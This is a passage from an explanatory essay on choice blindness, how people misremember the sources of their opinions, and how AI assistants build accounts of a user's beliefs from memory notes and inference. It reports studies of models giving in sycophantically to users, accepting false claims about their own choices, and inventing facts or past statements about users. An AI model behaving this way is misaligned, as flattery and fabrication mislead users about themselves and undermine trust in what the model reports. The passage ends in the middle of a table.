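In the first experiment, 140 people marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, from 0 to 100. One statement proposed putting the state back in charge of Swedish elementary schools. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only had to read each statement aloud and say what their mark meant, for example "I agree with that to some extent". The other half also had to explain why they held the view. Anyone could press a button to change an answer.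 All participants rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

Participants corrected 48 percent of the false answers in the first experiment and 50 percent in the second. Those who had to explain themselves corrected more (53 percent against 44 in the first experiment, 56 against 46 in the second), though these differences were not statistically significant. In the second experiment, participants also took a reasoning test of three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. High scorers corrected more often, as did people who had been confident in their original answers.

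The researchers' combined analysis of both experiments implies the following average shifts towards the false answer, in points on the 100-point scale.

| What participants did with the false answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it, with no request for reasons | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted it and argued for it | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected it, with no request for reasons | 3.0 | 1.5 |
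| Corrected it, in the group that gave reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |

A week later, 41 percent of the altered answers that participants had accepted in the first experiment, and 47 percent in the second, were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer. The figures for unaltered answers were 12 and 17 percent.

The evidence that a false answer can move an opinion is strong, because the tablet selected at random which answers to change. Within minutes, opinions moved 12 to 13 points further on the statements with changed answers than on the untouched ones, counting all changed answers, including those that people corrected. A week later the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

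The evidence that arguing adds to the effect is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers assigned people at random to give reasons or not, but people decided for themselves whether to correct an answer. If giving reasons led people with firmer opinions to correct their answers, the people left in the "accepted and argued" row would be those whose opinions were easiest to change. When the researchers counted all the changed answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points shortly afterwards in each experiment, and neither result was statistically significant. Arguing could still have two effects that partly cancel out, by helping some people notice the mistake and moving others' opinions further towards the changed answer.

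Even if arguing for a false answer does shift people's views, the amount of arguing may not matter. People who accepted a false answer and talked about it for longer did not shift more than those who were brief. Among people who corrected the answer, however, those who took longer moved slightly further towards the false one. The researchers had noticed that people who made corrections often began by defending the false answer and then backed out.

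### People who notice and say nothing

Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the face experiment contradicted the idea that some participants spotted the swap but were too polite or embarrassed to mention it. In the tablet experiments, participants could correct an answer by pressing a button, without accusing anyone. Strandberg reports that those who did so hardly ever suspected a trick and usually said they had made a mistake or changed their minds. The lasting shifts also count against silent noticing as a complete explanation, since people who knew that an answer wasn't theirs would have little reason to move towards it a week later.

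Participants can be partly aware of a swap, though. Johansson and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that they would probably have recorded more detections if they had made participants say, at each choice, whether a swap had occurred. They relied on spontaneous remarks instead because people in ordinary conversation do not look for tricks.

The gap between noticing and objecting is clearest in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Wu asked 50 online participants to read 20 pairs of AI responses and pick the better one in each pair, a task AI companies use to collect preferences for training their models. After four of these choices, Wu presented the rejected response as the one the participant had picked and asked them to justify picking it. Participants objected to only 9 percent of the 200 swaps.

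Their written justifications were less uniform than that figure suggests.

| What the justification described | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they chose | 9% |
| The response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the wrong text. Wu interprets the 34.5 percent as a sign of implicit memory. Some of these participants may also have barely looked at the new page and explained the choice they remembered making, which would explain why they missed the swap but gave a reason that fitted their real choice.

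Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them described the swaps in a final questionnaire, although they had not objected to any. Wu also cites recent pupil measurements suggesting that some people detect a swap without reporting it. The 91 percent is therefore a better measure of how rarely people object than of how rarely they notice. An assistant that has just explained a user's opinion faces a similar problem, because it can see whether the user objects but not what they noticed.

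Wu put fifteen language models through a similar test, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all of them smaller or older than today's leading models. Each model judged 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices, and Wu then calmly and falsely told it that it had preferred the other response. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 percent of the time. The models had an advantage over the human participants because their original answers were still in the conversation. When Wu asked the models to state their choices without giving reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false claim, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 52 percent.

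Disagreement had a much larger effect on most of the models. Wu correctly told them which response they had chosen, but added that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with a clean version of this test, the median rate of giving in was 91 percent. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear. An assistant that behaved this way might abandon a correct account of Ruth's opinion as soon as she disliked it. Their eventual agreement would then be poor evidence that they were right.

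### Guided description

People may detect many more swaps if they have help describing their choices. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment but gave participants expert guidance in describing some of their choices. With guidance, participants detected 80 percent of swaps, whereas people detect 20.4 percent under the ordinary procedure.

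The guidance was an elicitation interview, in which the interviewer helps someone mentally return to a particular moment and describe how it unfolded, including what they looked at and felt. The interviewer avoids asking why, since the person might answer with a theory. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through specific mental acts.

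However, a participant can detect a swap just by remembering which face they chose, without knowing what made them choose it. The interview may have strengthened that memory or made people more suspicious. The 80 percent figure also comes from a single experiment. Neither the 2018 tablet experiments nor Wu's included guided interviews, so they don't show whether the result replicates. A good replication would compare the interview with an equally long conversation that did not direct attention to the moment of choice.

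### A mistake about the choice, or a new choice

Suppose a survey moved Ruth's mark and she then explained why she supports new reactors. She might still oppose them and be mistaken about her own opinion, which Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett call choice error. Or she might have started to support them without realising she had changed her mind, which they call choice change.

They argue that choice change fits at least some of the experiments, especially those on moral and political opinions. If someone sincerely states a preference and gives good reasons for it, others should normally believe them, even if they said the opposite earlier, because people do change their minds. Later behaviour also tends to match the new preference. When participants in one face experiment saw the same pairs again, they chose the faces they had defended, not the ones they had originally picked.

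But a later choice can match for another reason. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen. Someone with that false memory might choose the picture again to be consistent. Strandberg and colleagues think something similar happened with political opinions, and that people worked out their views partly from what they believed they had answered before. A person who gave equal weight to their memories of the real answer and the false one would end up about halfway between them, which is roughly where the average accepted answer was a few minutes later.

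The 2018 results probably include both brief mistakes and real changes of opinion. After a week, more than half of the accepted answers were back on their original side of the midpoint or exactly on it, which suggests that many people had only been mistaken about their opinion for a short time. The other answers more likely reflect real changes, although some people would have crossed the midpoint anyway.

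On both readings, Ruth would wrongly believe that she had marked her support for reactors, and her reasons could not explain the mark she really made. But if her opinion had changed, those reasons might now help to sustain her support for reactors, even though she had invented them to explain an answer she never gave.

### What a user's agreement is worth

In the 2018 experiments, people let about half of the false answers stand. If they would also have accepted every true one, their acceptance would be evidence as strong as Ruth's "yes" in the earlier example, which raised the probability of a claim from 30 percent to about 46 percent. If people accepted false claims as often as they missed face swaps, 74 percent of the time, a "yes" would raise the probability only to 37 percent. At Wu's 91 percent, the probability would rise only to 32 percent, so a "yes" would be almost worthless as evidence.

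These figures can't be applied directly to Ruth's conversation with the assistant. The experimenters planted a false record of something each person had just done, and people had good reason to trust it. The assistant is only guessing about Ruth's childhood, and she knows it wasn't there, which should make her readier to object.

In other ways Ruth's task is harder. Participants could compare a false answer with the one they had given minutes earlier and with the opinion they still held. Ruth has much less she can use to check a claim about her childhood. The claim also fits her opinion, whereas the false answers contradicted what participants had said. Ruth feels strongly about nuclear power, so she would probably notice if someone told her that she supported it. Her strong feelings don't help her in the same way to notice a wrong explanation of why she opposes it.

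Ruth might say "yes" and add that she remembers how nervous everyone was about the plant when she was growing up. That memory could be real. But people in these experiments supplied details just as readily for choices they had never made, so the assistant would need other evidence that the memory was real and had shaped her opinion.

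## What people remember about how their opinions formed

Participants in the choice blindness experiments explained choices they had made minutes earlier. Ruth is forty-six and came to oppose nuclear power at twenty-three, so she has to rely on much older memories. She still knows a lot that no assistant could guess, such as whom she lived with and which friends she argued with, and a question about old flatmates might remind her of the meetings. But to tell whether the meetings changed her mind, she would need to know what she thought before them and what she would think now if she had never gone.

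### Remembering an earlier opinion

Bem and McConnell (1970) asked university students how much control students should have over the courses their university offered. A week later the students wrote essays arguing against student control, which moved their opinions in that direction. When the researchers asked students to recall their original answers, they gave answers close to the opinions the essay writers now held.

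Goethals and Reckman (1973) found the same thing after a conversation. According to the psychology blog post *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, they first asked high-school students for their opinions on several issues, including busing children between schools to achieve racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students discussed busing in small groups whose members all agreed, except for an accomplice of the researchers who argued strongly for the other side. The students moved towards the accomplice's position. The original opinions they remembered holding were closer to their new opinions than to what they had first said.

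Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, studied beliefs about a factual question, whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Students rated their belief from 1 to 9 at the start of a semester, and the researchers invited back those with clear views on either side. About two months later, 128 students in one experiment and 117 in another read an article of about 1,900 words that either supported or opposed their view. They then rated their belief again and tried to recall their first rating. In the table, 1 is the strongest form of a student's original view, 5 is unsure and 9 is the strongest form of the opposite view.

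| | First rating | Rating after reading | Recalled first rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing article | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, supporting article | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, opposing article | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, supporting article | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Some of the error in the last column would occur even if students hadn't changed their minds. A student who first answered 1 can only misremember in one direction, so recollections drift towards the middle. This drift was about 0.4 points in both experiments, judging by the students who read a supporting article. Even allowing for it, the opposing article moved students' recollections about two-thirds as far as it moved their beliefs.

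The average recollection stayed on the original side of the scale, so students typically remembered a milder version of their old view. Those who understood the article better were no better at recalling what they had believed. But few students had children, and Wolfe and Williams suggest that some may have formed a belief only when they filled in the first questionnaire, which would have left them little to remember. People may have a much better memory of views they have argued for in public. Ruth had probably given reactors little thought before she met her flatmate, so she too may have had little earlier opinion to remember.

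Markus (1986) found similar errors over nine years. The survey he used asked former high-school students and their parents about political issues in 1973, then in 1982 asked for their current views and what they had said in 1973. Their recollections followed their 1982 views much more closely than their actual 1973 answers. The main exception was the former students' memory of how liberal or conservative they had been overall.

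Ross (1989) proposed that such errors arise because people reconstruct an old opinion by starting from their current one and asking whether opinions of that kind usually change. If they assume stability, as the busing students seem to have done, they report their current view as their old one. If they assume change, they can overestimate how much their opinion has changed. Conway and Ross (1984) studied students who took a study-skills course that did little for their grades. Afterwards, the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the course look effective. Wolfe and Williams offer a second explanation, that a current belief comes to mind more easily than an old one, and note that both explanations could be true.

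Assuming that her opinion has never changed could also mislead Ruth about its cause. If she thinks she has always been uneasy about reactors, she will look for a cause early in her life, and Three Mile Island is the obvious candidate. She will also rule out the flatmate, because she met her at twenty-three and thinks she already held the opinion as a child.

### Keeping a claim and losing its source

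People often remember a claim long after they forget where they heard it. Each time they use the claim, they practise recalling it, but they rarely need to recall the conversation or article it came from. Ruth may have heard the waste argument at a campaign meeting and now believe she read it in a newspaper or worked it out herself.

A source can also lose its influence before people forget it completely. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles on questions such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. They attributed the same article either to a trustworthy source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, or to an untrustworthy one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first the trustworthy sources changed many more opinions, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. In a follow-up, Kelman and Hovland (1953) found that the difference returned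 when they reminded people who had made the argument. The students still remembered something about the source but had stopped using it when they thought about the claim. A reminder might likewise help Ruth connect an argument with the person who made it.

People can forget the arguments too and still keep the opinion they formed from them. Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau (1995) showed people material from a fictional election campaign. Participants soon forgot most of it, but their ratings of the candidates still reflected what they had read. This fits a process in which people adjust their overall impression as they take in each piece of information, then forget the information. Ruth's memory of the meetings would be similar, since she came away opposed but has forgotten most of what the speakers said. If she searches her memory for reasons, she will find the ones she has used recently, whether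 or not they persuaded her.

### Following a party and crediting the policy

People can misjudge what influenced them even when they saw it only minutes earlier. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge a welfare policy described in a news article, varying how generous the policy was and which party supported it. Once students knew their party's position, their attitudes depended almost entirely on it, even when they thought carefully about the policy. The policy's content and their own ideology made little difference. Yet the students attributed their attitudes to the policy's content and their own political philosophy. They denied that their party had influenced them, although they expected it to influence other people.

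In Cohen's last study, the party's endorsement changed what students assumed the policy would do and how moral it seemed. So a student who said "I support it because it helps poor families" wasn't necessarily wrong. They may have been naming the consideration that persuaded them, like Sandis's professor, whose bad mood made an essay seem badly structured. But the student missed why the policy seemed likely to help. If Ruth's flatmate influenced her in this way, Ruth could truthfully say that the dangers of reactors convinced her without mentioning that her flatmate made them seem so serious.

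Later research supports the idea that parties influence people's opinions, but not that this influence almost completely outweighs a policy's content. Berinsky (2009) asked 4,019 American adults about military intervention in South Korea. Changing both parties' positions from opposition to support raised participants' support by 12 to 22 percent, while changing the reasons and likely casualties moved it by 5 to 12 percent. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a recent study by Ryan McKay and a colleague, who found that clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party. Encouraging people to think harder about politics had no measurable effect.

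These studies provide less evidence about whether people notice the influence. Cohen's findings on that point come from samples of 28 to 79 students, so they deserve less confidence than the evidence for the effect of party positions. *Thinking About Thinking* (2026), a review of 108 studies, concludes that people are rarely wholly unaware of how they make judgments, though their understanding is often inaccurate or incomplete.

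### Asking what changed someone's mind

Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a polling firm asked 575 registered voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct had made them more or less likely to support the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. Twenty-nine percent said "more likely". In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) think that many of them meant that they supported him anyway. Survey researchers use the term response substitution when people answer a question they would rather have been asked, in this case how strongly they support someone instead of whether their support changed.

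The question is also hard to answer honestly. The effect of a piece of information on someone's opinion is a difference:

effect = opinion with the information − opinion without it

People who have the information know their current opinion but have to imagine the one they would hold without it. A question such as "did this make you more or less supportive?" requires them to work out both opinions and compare them in one step. In Graham and Coppock's alternative, the counterfactual format, people first give their current opinion and then say what they would have answered if they had not known the information.

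They compared the formats using facts that few participants would have known, such as an accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota. One group read about Cornish, including the accusation, and answered the usual question about change. In another group, only a random half read about the accusation. Everyone in that group rated their support for Cornish from 1 to 7, then said how they would have rated him if they had been in the other half. The difference between the two halves' first ratings gives the accusation's average effect, without participants having to know what influenced them.

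| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Said the accusation made them less likely to support him | 87% | 24% |
| Said it made no difference | 11% | 57% |
| Average change people estimated in the counterfactual format | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Average effect in the randomised comparison | +0.02 | −2.01 |

Answers to the usual question suggested that Cornish had lost support mainly among Democrats, but the loss was among Republicans. Democrats probably hadn't supported him much to begin with. Answers in the counterfactual format correctly placed the loss among Republicans, although Republicans still estimated only about half the real effect.

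Graham and Coppock made twenty such comparisons, covering ten pieces of information and both parties. Estimates from the usual question had the wrong direction in twelve of them, slightly worse than chance, while those from the counterfactual format had the wrong direction in three. A later *Errata* notes that in two of those three, neither the estimate nor the real effect was distinguishable from zero. The exception was the Democrats' estimate for Cornish. The counterfactual estimate still differed significantly from the experimental result in six of the twenty comparisons.

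Errors in answers to the usual question tend to lean toward the views people already hold. Supporters report becoming more supportive, and opponents report becoming more opposed (Barari et al., 2025). When Graham and Coppock let people state their overall opinion first, the share who then reported any change was 10 percentage points lower. If an assistant asked Ruth whether Three Mile Island had made her more opposed to nuclear power, she might answer "Yes, much more" and mean only that she is very opposed.

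It would be better to ask what she would think if she had grown up in Kansas, but she would have to imagine a different life, while Graham and Coppock's participants only had to imagine not knowing one fact. Graham and Coppock also describe the answers as people's beliefs about causes, not as measurements of the causes. They checked averages for groups, which can be right even when many individuals are wrong.

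A panel survey provided a harder test by interviewing the same people before and after Donald Trump's criminal conviction in May 2024. Before the verdict, about 10 percent of his supporters said they would not vote for him if the jury found him guilty. Afterward, about 60 percent of those who had supported him before the verdict said the conviction made them much more likely to vote for him. Comparing people's voting intentions before and after showed almost no effect, even among the supporters who had predicted they would leave him. Predicting a reaction is different from looking back on one, but these people did not judge their own reactions accurately by imagining another version of events.

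### Which questions memory can answer

Ruth's memory is more useful for what happened to her than for how it affected her. The Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar recorded about 2,400 events from his own life over six years and later tested his memory of them. Being reminded what had happened, who was there or where it took place often helped him recall an event, but the date alone hardly ever did. One man's diary can't show how well other people remember, but it suggests that asking Ruth about her old flatmates would work better than asking what happened to her in a particular year.

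Even memories of events can shift to fit current opinions. Schoen (2011) notes that many people, when asked how they voted in the past, name the party they now prefer. Feelings are even easier to reconstruct. Winkielman and Schwarz (2001), in *How pleasant was your childhood*, asked people to recall either a few childhood events or many, which is harder. People who found it hard and had been led to believe that unpleasant memories fade concluded that their childhoods had been less happy. Similarly, an assistant might tell Ruth that people often block out childhood fears. If she couldn't remember being afraid of the plant, she might then take that as a sign that she had been.

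| Question for Ruth | How well memory is likely to answer it |
|---|---|
| Whom did you live with, and did any of them care about nuclear power? | Fairly well, especially with a reminder |
| Did you go to any meetings or protests? | Fairly well, though a "no" may only mean that she has forgotten |
| When was that? | Fairly well for the period of her life, poorly for the exact date |
| Where did you first hear the waste argument? | Often poorly |
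| What did you think about reactors before then? | Poorly, with a pull towards what she thinks now |
| How much did the meetings change your mind? | Badly |
| What would you think if you had never gone? | Probably better than the previous question, but still a guess |

Answers about people and events can't prove what caused Ruth's opinion, but they can count against an explanation. Suppose she remembers writing to her college newspaper at twenty-two in favour of a new reactor. Childhood fear would then be a much less likely source of her opposition, and it would make more sense to look for a cause in the following year. She might also find the letter, which would show what she thought at the time without relying on her memory.

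## How an assistant produces an account of a user's belief

A user who wants to know why she holds a belief can look for old letters or phone a former flatmate, but an assistant has only text: what she writes in the conversation, notes the software has kept about her, and the contents of any files and accounts she has connected. The model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people in general, then combines everything into a single explanation. Each step can introduce errors.

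### Notes, files and past conversations

Unless memory is turned off, an assistant in a new conversation usually has more information about Ruth than what she has just typed. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou's *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026 and found that all five keep information from earlier conversations unless the user opts out. According to *PersistBench* (2026), assistants increasingly store this information as text, which the software adds to the model's input. A note such as "User distrusts large companies" then appears alongside Ruth's own words. Unless the note records its source, the input doesn't show whether Ruth said this or an assistant inferred it from an earlier conversation.

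ChatGPT used to save notes only during a conversation, usually after a cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Since April 2025 it has also picked out things to remember from past chats in the background, a process OpenAI calls "dreaming". According to OpenAI's help pages, it can also remember information from uploaded files and connected apps.

Since August 2026, Claude has added topics to its memory during a chat instead of summarising the chat afterwards, according to Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026). Claude can also work with a user's Gmail and Google Drive. By default, its memory excludes sensitive subjects such as health or beliefs, but users can choose to include them, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. So Claude might remember that Ruth grew up near Harrisburg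 but not that she opposes nuclear power. An email in which she and her old flatmate reminisced about the meetings would be better evidence of why she opposes it than either fact, but Claude would have to look for it in her inbox.

Users ask for very few of the memories an assistant saves about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories from users who donated their ChatGPT histories, and found that ChatGPT had saved 96 percent of the memories without an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share for 7,051 memory updates. About half the memories in the first study contained psychological information, such as one user's fear of failure when making career decisions.

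Most of the notes stay close to what people wrote. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each memory with the user's history, and it rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. The 9 percent figure may be too high, because GPT-4o had no access to files users had uploaded. But some notes went beyond what the user had written. When someone asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", although the person could have been choosing a present. *MemGuard* (2026) gives a more serious example, in which a user's remark is stretched into "User has anxiety disorder".

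An assistant can also later treat its own suggestion as a fact about the user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of conversation histories in which an assistant proposed something, such as turning down all sales pitches. In one history the user agreed, and in the other the user moved on without answering. When a sales pitch arrived weeks later, the assistant should have declined it in the first case and asked the user in the second. None of the 24 combinations of models and memory systems tested got both cases right in more than 23 percent of pairs. These were tests of actions, but the same could happen with explanations. If an assistant tells Ruth that Three Mile Island shaped her views and she changes the subject, it may treat that explanation as settled the next time she asks.

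Ruth could check her stored memories for such mistakes, but she might not find them all. In Jarin and colleagues' audit, the memories that users could see contained about 20 percent fewer personal details than the assistants had stored.

### What the user's words can show

Even an accurate set of notes rarely identifies the cause of a belief. To fill the gap, the model draws on what it has learned about why people usually hold that belief. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which Ruth's words should change such a guess:

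P(cause | belief, words) ∝ P(words | cause, belief) × P(cause | belief)

The left side is the probability of a cause, given the belief and what the user has said. P(cause | belief) is the probability of that cause before the user says anything more, and it is based on general patterns. P(words | cause, belief) is how likely the user would be to say those words if that were the cause. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the final probabilities, one calculates the right side for each possible cause and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

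Suppose an assistant has a note that Ruth grew up near Harrisburg. Suppose also that only two things could have first turned her against reactors, the accident or someone she knew. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.7 for the accident and 0.3 for the acquaintance. Ruth then writes, "No town should have to live next to one of those things." She would be equally likely to write this in either case, say with probability 0.5. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the accident and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the acquaintance. Dividing each by their total, 0.5, gives 0.7 and 0.3 again.

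The assistant has learned nothing about what caused the user's belief, but it could still write, "You grew up next to a plant that failed, so you know what it means for a town to live with one." That sentence sounds personal because it mentions the user's home town and echoes her words, but it is no more likely to be right than the assistant's original guess.

Suppose the assistant then asks Ruth whether she was ever close to anyone who campaigned against nuclear power, and she says that a flatmate took her to some meetings when she was twenty-three. If the probability of such an answer is 0.1 when the accident caused her belief and 0.8 when an acquaintance did, her answer multiplies the odds in favour of an acquaintance over the accident by eight.

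| | The accident | Someone she knew |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Chance of the remark about towns | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability after the remark | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Chance of the answer about the flatmate | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Probability after the answer | 0.23 | 0.77 |

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the accident had turned only 30 percent of such people against reactors, the assistant's 0.7 would be far too high, and Ruth's remark about towns would not correct it. Starting from 0.3, her answer about the flatmate would lower the probability that the accident was the cause to about 0.05.

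A language model may not do this calculation. The formula gives the confidence that the evidence justifies, which is often much lower than the confidence the answer conveys.

### Turning guesses into a story

A language model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on everything before it. Once an answer has said that Ruth cares about imposed burdens, a sentence about her home town follows easily, and so does one about nuclear waste, another burden. The sentences make each other more believable because they fit together, but they fit because the model generated each one to follow from the earlier text, so their coherence is not evidence about Ruth.

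Adding more claims also makes it less likely that the whole account is true. If an answer makes three independent claims, each with a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Yet a reader may well find the three together more convincing than any one alone.

### Expecting people to be too rational

To judge how well Ruth's words fit a possible cause of her belief, an assistant needs some theory of how people think. If the theory assumes people are more rational than they are, the assistant will tend to overestimate how often good arguments cause beliefs. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a bias of this kind in five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

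One study used 9,831 problems from an earlier experiment in which people chose between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, which here is $5 for both options. In the classic theory, a rational person picks the gamble with the higher expected value. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule and 0.61 with people's real choices. Its predictions of what monkeys would choose were less rational, and closer to what the human participants had done.

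Step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-4o's predictions. Without it, they had a correlation of 0.48 with people's choices. But reasoning also made the predictions follow the expected value rule much more closely than people's choices did.

Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse task, inferring what people want from what they choose. For example, someone who takes one sweet when they could have had two others probably likes that sweet a lot. The models compared 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular item, and GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. People also interpret each other's choices as if everyone were rational. An assistant that overrates the waste argument as a cause of Ruth's opinion may convince her easily, because she is inclined to make the same mistake.

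But gambles with stated odds are very different from opinions about nuclear power. A model's training data also includes many claims that fear drives opposition to reactors, which could lead its explanations to understate people's rationality instead. The experiments are a reason to check whether an assistant's accounts overstate people's rationality, but they don't show the size of any such bias.

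### Preferring flattering motives

An assistant may also give a more pleasant explanation when a less pleasant one is more likely to be true. Training could encourage this form of sycophancy because companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Suppose Ruth would approve of "you find the waste argument convincing" 90 percent of the time and "you feel dread and then look for reasons" 50 percent of the time, whichever is true. A model trained only to win her approval would give the first explanation even if the second were three times as likely to be true.

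There is good evidence that models give in to users, including Wu's finding that most of them abandoned a stated choice when told the other was better. There is less evidence about how they describe people's motives. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) treats sycophancy as a cost of personalising answers, and cites a study titled *Interaction context often increases sycophancy in LLMs*. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that a user's profile and history can bias even factual answers towards what suits the user. Stored information could plausibly have the same effect on accounts of motives, which are much harder to check than facts. But these studies don't measure how often an assistant replaces an unflattering motive with a nicer one.

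This error would also be hard to recognise in a single answer. Most people would rather hear that an argument persuaded them than that they were frightened, so an assistant that flatters users and one that overestimates how rational people are would often give the same explanation. Ruth's assistant might have included the waste argument for either reason.

### Correcting a belief instead of explaining it

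Some beliefs rest on mistakes. Suppose Ruth thought a power reactor could explode like an atomic bomb, which it can't. That mistake could be a large part of why she dreads reactors. If an assistant only corrected it, its account would leave out a cause of her opposition.

Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested how 24 models handle users' beliefs, using a set of 13,000 questions called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation). In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, Zou gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT they believe humans use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks it what fraction the user believes people use. The model explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering "10 percent".

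Models released since May 2024 were on average 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). For beliefs attributed to someone else, as in "Mary believes that…", the gap was only 1.6 percent. The models could therefore usually separate a false belief from the facts, but they seem to habitually correct the person they are talking to. That habit may be easier to change than an inability to represent what someone believes.

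KaBLE tests whether a model acknowledges a belief, not whether it can explain one. An assistant could tell Ruth that reactors can't explode like bombs and still say that her belief that they can may have contributed to her dread. But if it won't acknowledge that she holds this false belief, it can hardly include the belief among her reasons.

### Inventing facts about the user

Assistants also make claims about users that nothing in the conversation supports. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users, such as their job and what they did last weekend. The models then did six tasks, including writing a dating profile, describing the user's home and naming the user's main source of stress. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked whether 143,616 claims in the answers went beyond the evidence. It agreed with a human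 annotator on 95 percent of a sample of 400 claims.

On average, 41.6 percent of a model's claims were unsupported. The rate ranged from 27 percent for choosing a birthday present to 58 percent for describing the user's home. The question about stress is the most similar to asking why someone holds a belief, because both concern causes in a person's life that the model can't observe.

| Claims about what stresses the user | Share |
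|---|---|
| Restated something the user had said | 22.0% |
| Made a reasonable one-step inference | 38.2% |
| Relied on a stereotype | 9.1% |
| Had no basis in the evidence | 30.7% |

The judge marked a claim as unsupported even if it matched the fictional user's full profile, because the model had not seen that profile. Unsupported claims could therefore be true, but only by luck, which makes them close to confabulation. The instructions encouraged guessing by telling the models to be "specific and personalized", and some tasks, such as describing a stranger's home from three facts about their work and hobbies, can hardly be done without it. People who ask why they hold a belief also want a specific and personal answer, so the pressure to guess may be similar.

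Models made more unsupported claims about users who fitted common stereotypes (44.8 percent) than about those who defied them (37.0 percent). Ruth's home town seems an obvious explanation for her opinion, so an assistant may be especially likely to overstate its influence.

The form of the request mattered a great deal. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer about a user and briefly explain each inference, the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of them incorrect. The comparison is imperfect because a model can limit a list to safe inferences, while a letter of recommendation has to name achievements. Still, it suggests that models can often tell what the evidence supports but don't apply this when they write continuous prose.

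Asking a model afterwards which claims it made up is less reliable. Qwen3-8B, a small model, labelled 13 percent of its claims as unsupported, while the judge labelled 49 percent. Kimi-K2.5 labelled 58 percent as unsupported, compared with the judge's 43 percent. Most of the models were reasonably good at identifying which of their own answers had the most unsupported claims. But a model that labels few of its claims as unsupported may be counting weak evidence as support.

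An assistant can also keep an unsupported claim after receiving evidence against it. In a small trial with two fictional users, Sun and colleagues had models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. In the second round, GPT-5.5 recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". It kept this entry after the user described visiting a big city for the first time for fun. The instructions favoured keeping old entries but allowed the model to remove any that a new message directly contradicted.

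Inventing a statement by the user is worse than guessing at a trait, because the statement looks like evidence. One ChatGPT user reported online that the assistant told them they often complained about certain colleagues. When they asked for an example, it replied that they had described this many times, and only later corrected itself. This single account doesn't show how common the problem is. Meeting assistants make a related mistake even when they have a transcript. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) lists "mischaracterized intent" among their errors, such as saying that someone objected because of cost when the person had talked about appearance.

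The formula shows how much an invented statement can distort the assistant's confidence. Suppose Ruth's assistant wrongly recalled her saying that the plant terrified her as a child. Suppose also that the probability of her saying this was 0.8 if the accident was the cause and 0.1 if it wasn't. This error would then raise the assistant's probability that the accident was the cause from 0.70 to 0.95.

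### Which errors newer models have reduced

Newer models make some of these errors less often. The table compares older and newer models on the measures that have figures for both. For unsupported claims, it compares two small OpenAI models to reduce the effect of differences in size.

| Measure | Older | Newer |
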